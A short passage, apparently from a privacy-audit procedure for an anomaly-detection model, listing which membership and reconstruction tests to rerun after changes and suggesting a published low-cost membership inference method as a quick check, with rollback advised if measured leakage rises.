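| New features, kernel width, ν, software package or type of model | All tests |
| New access to scores or explanations | Membership and reconstruction with that access |

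For the quick test, *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) offers a method that works with as few as one reference model, because it also compares each candidate with other records from the same population. The paper tests the method on classifiers, so the operator should first check that it agrees with the full audit on the current detector. A sharp rise in measured leakage after retraining is a reason to restore the previous version and run the full audit before trying again.
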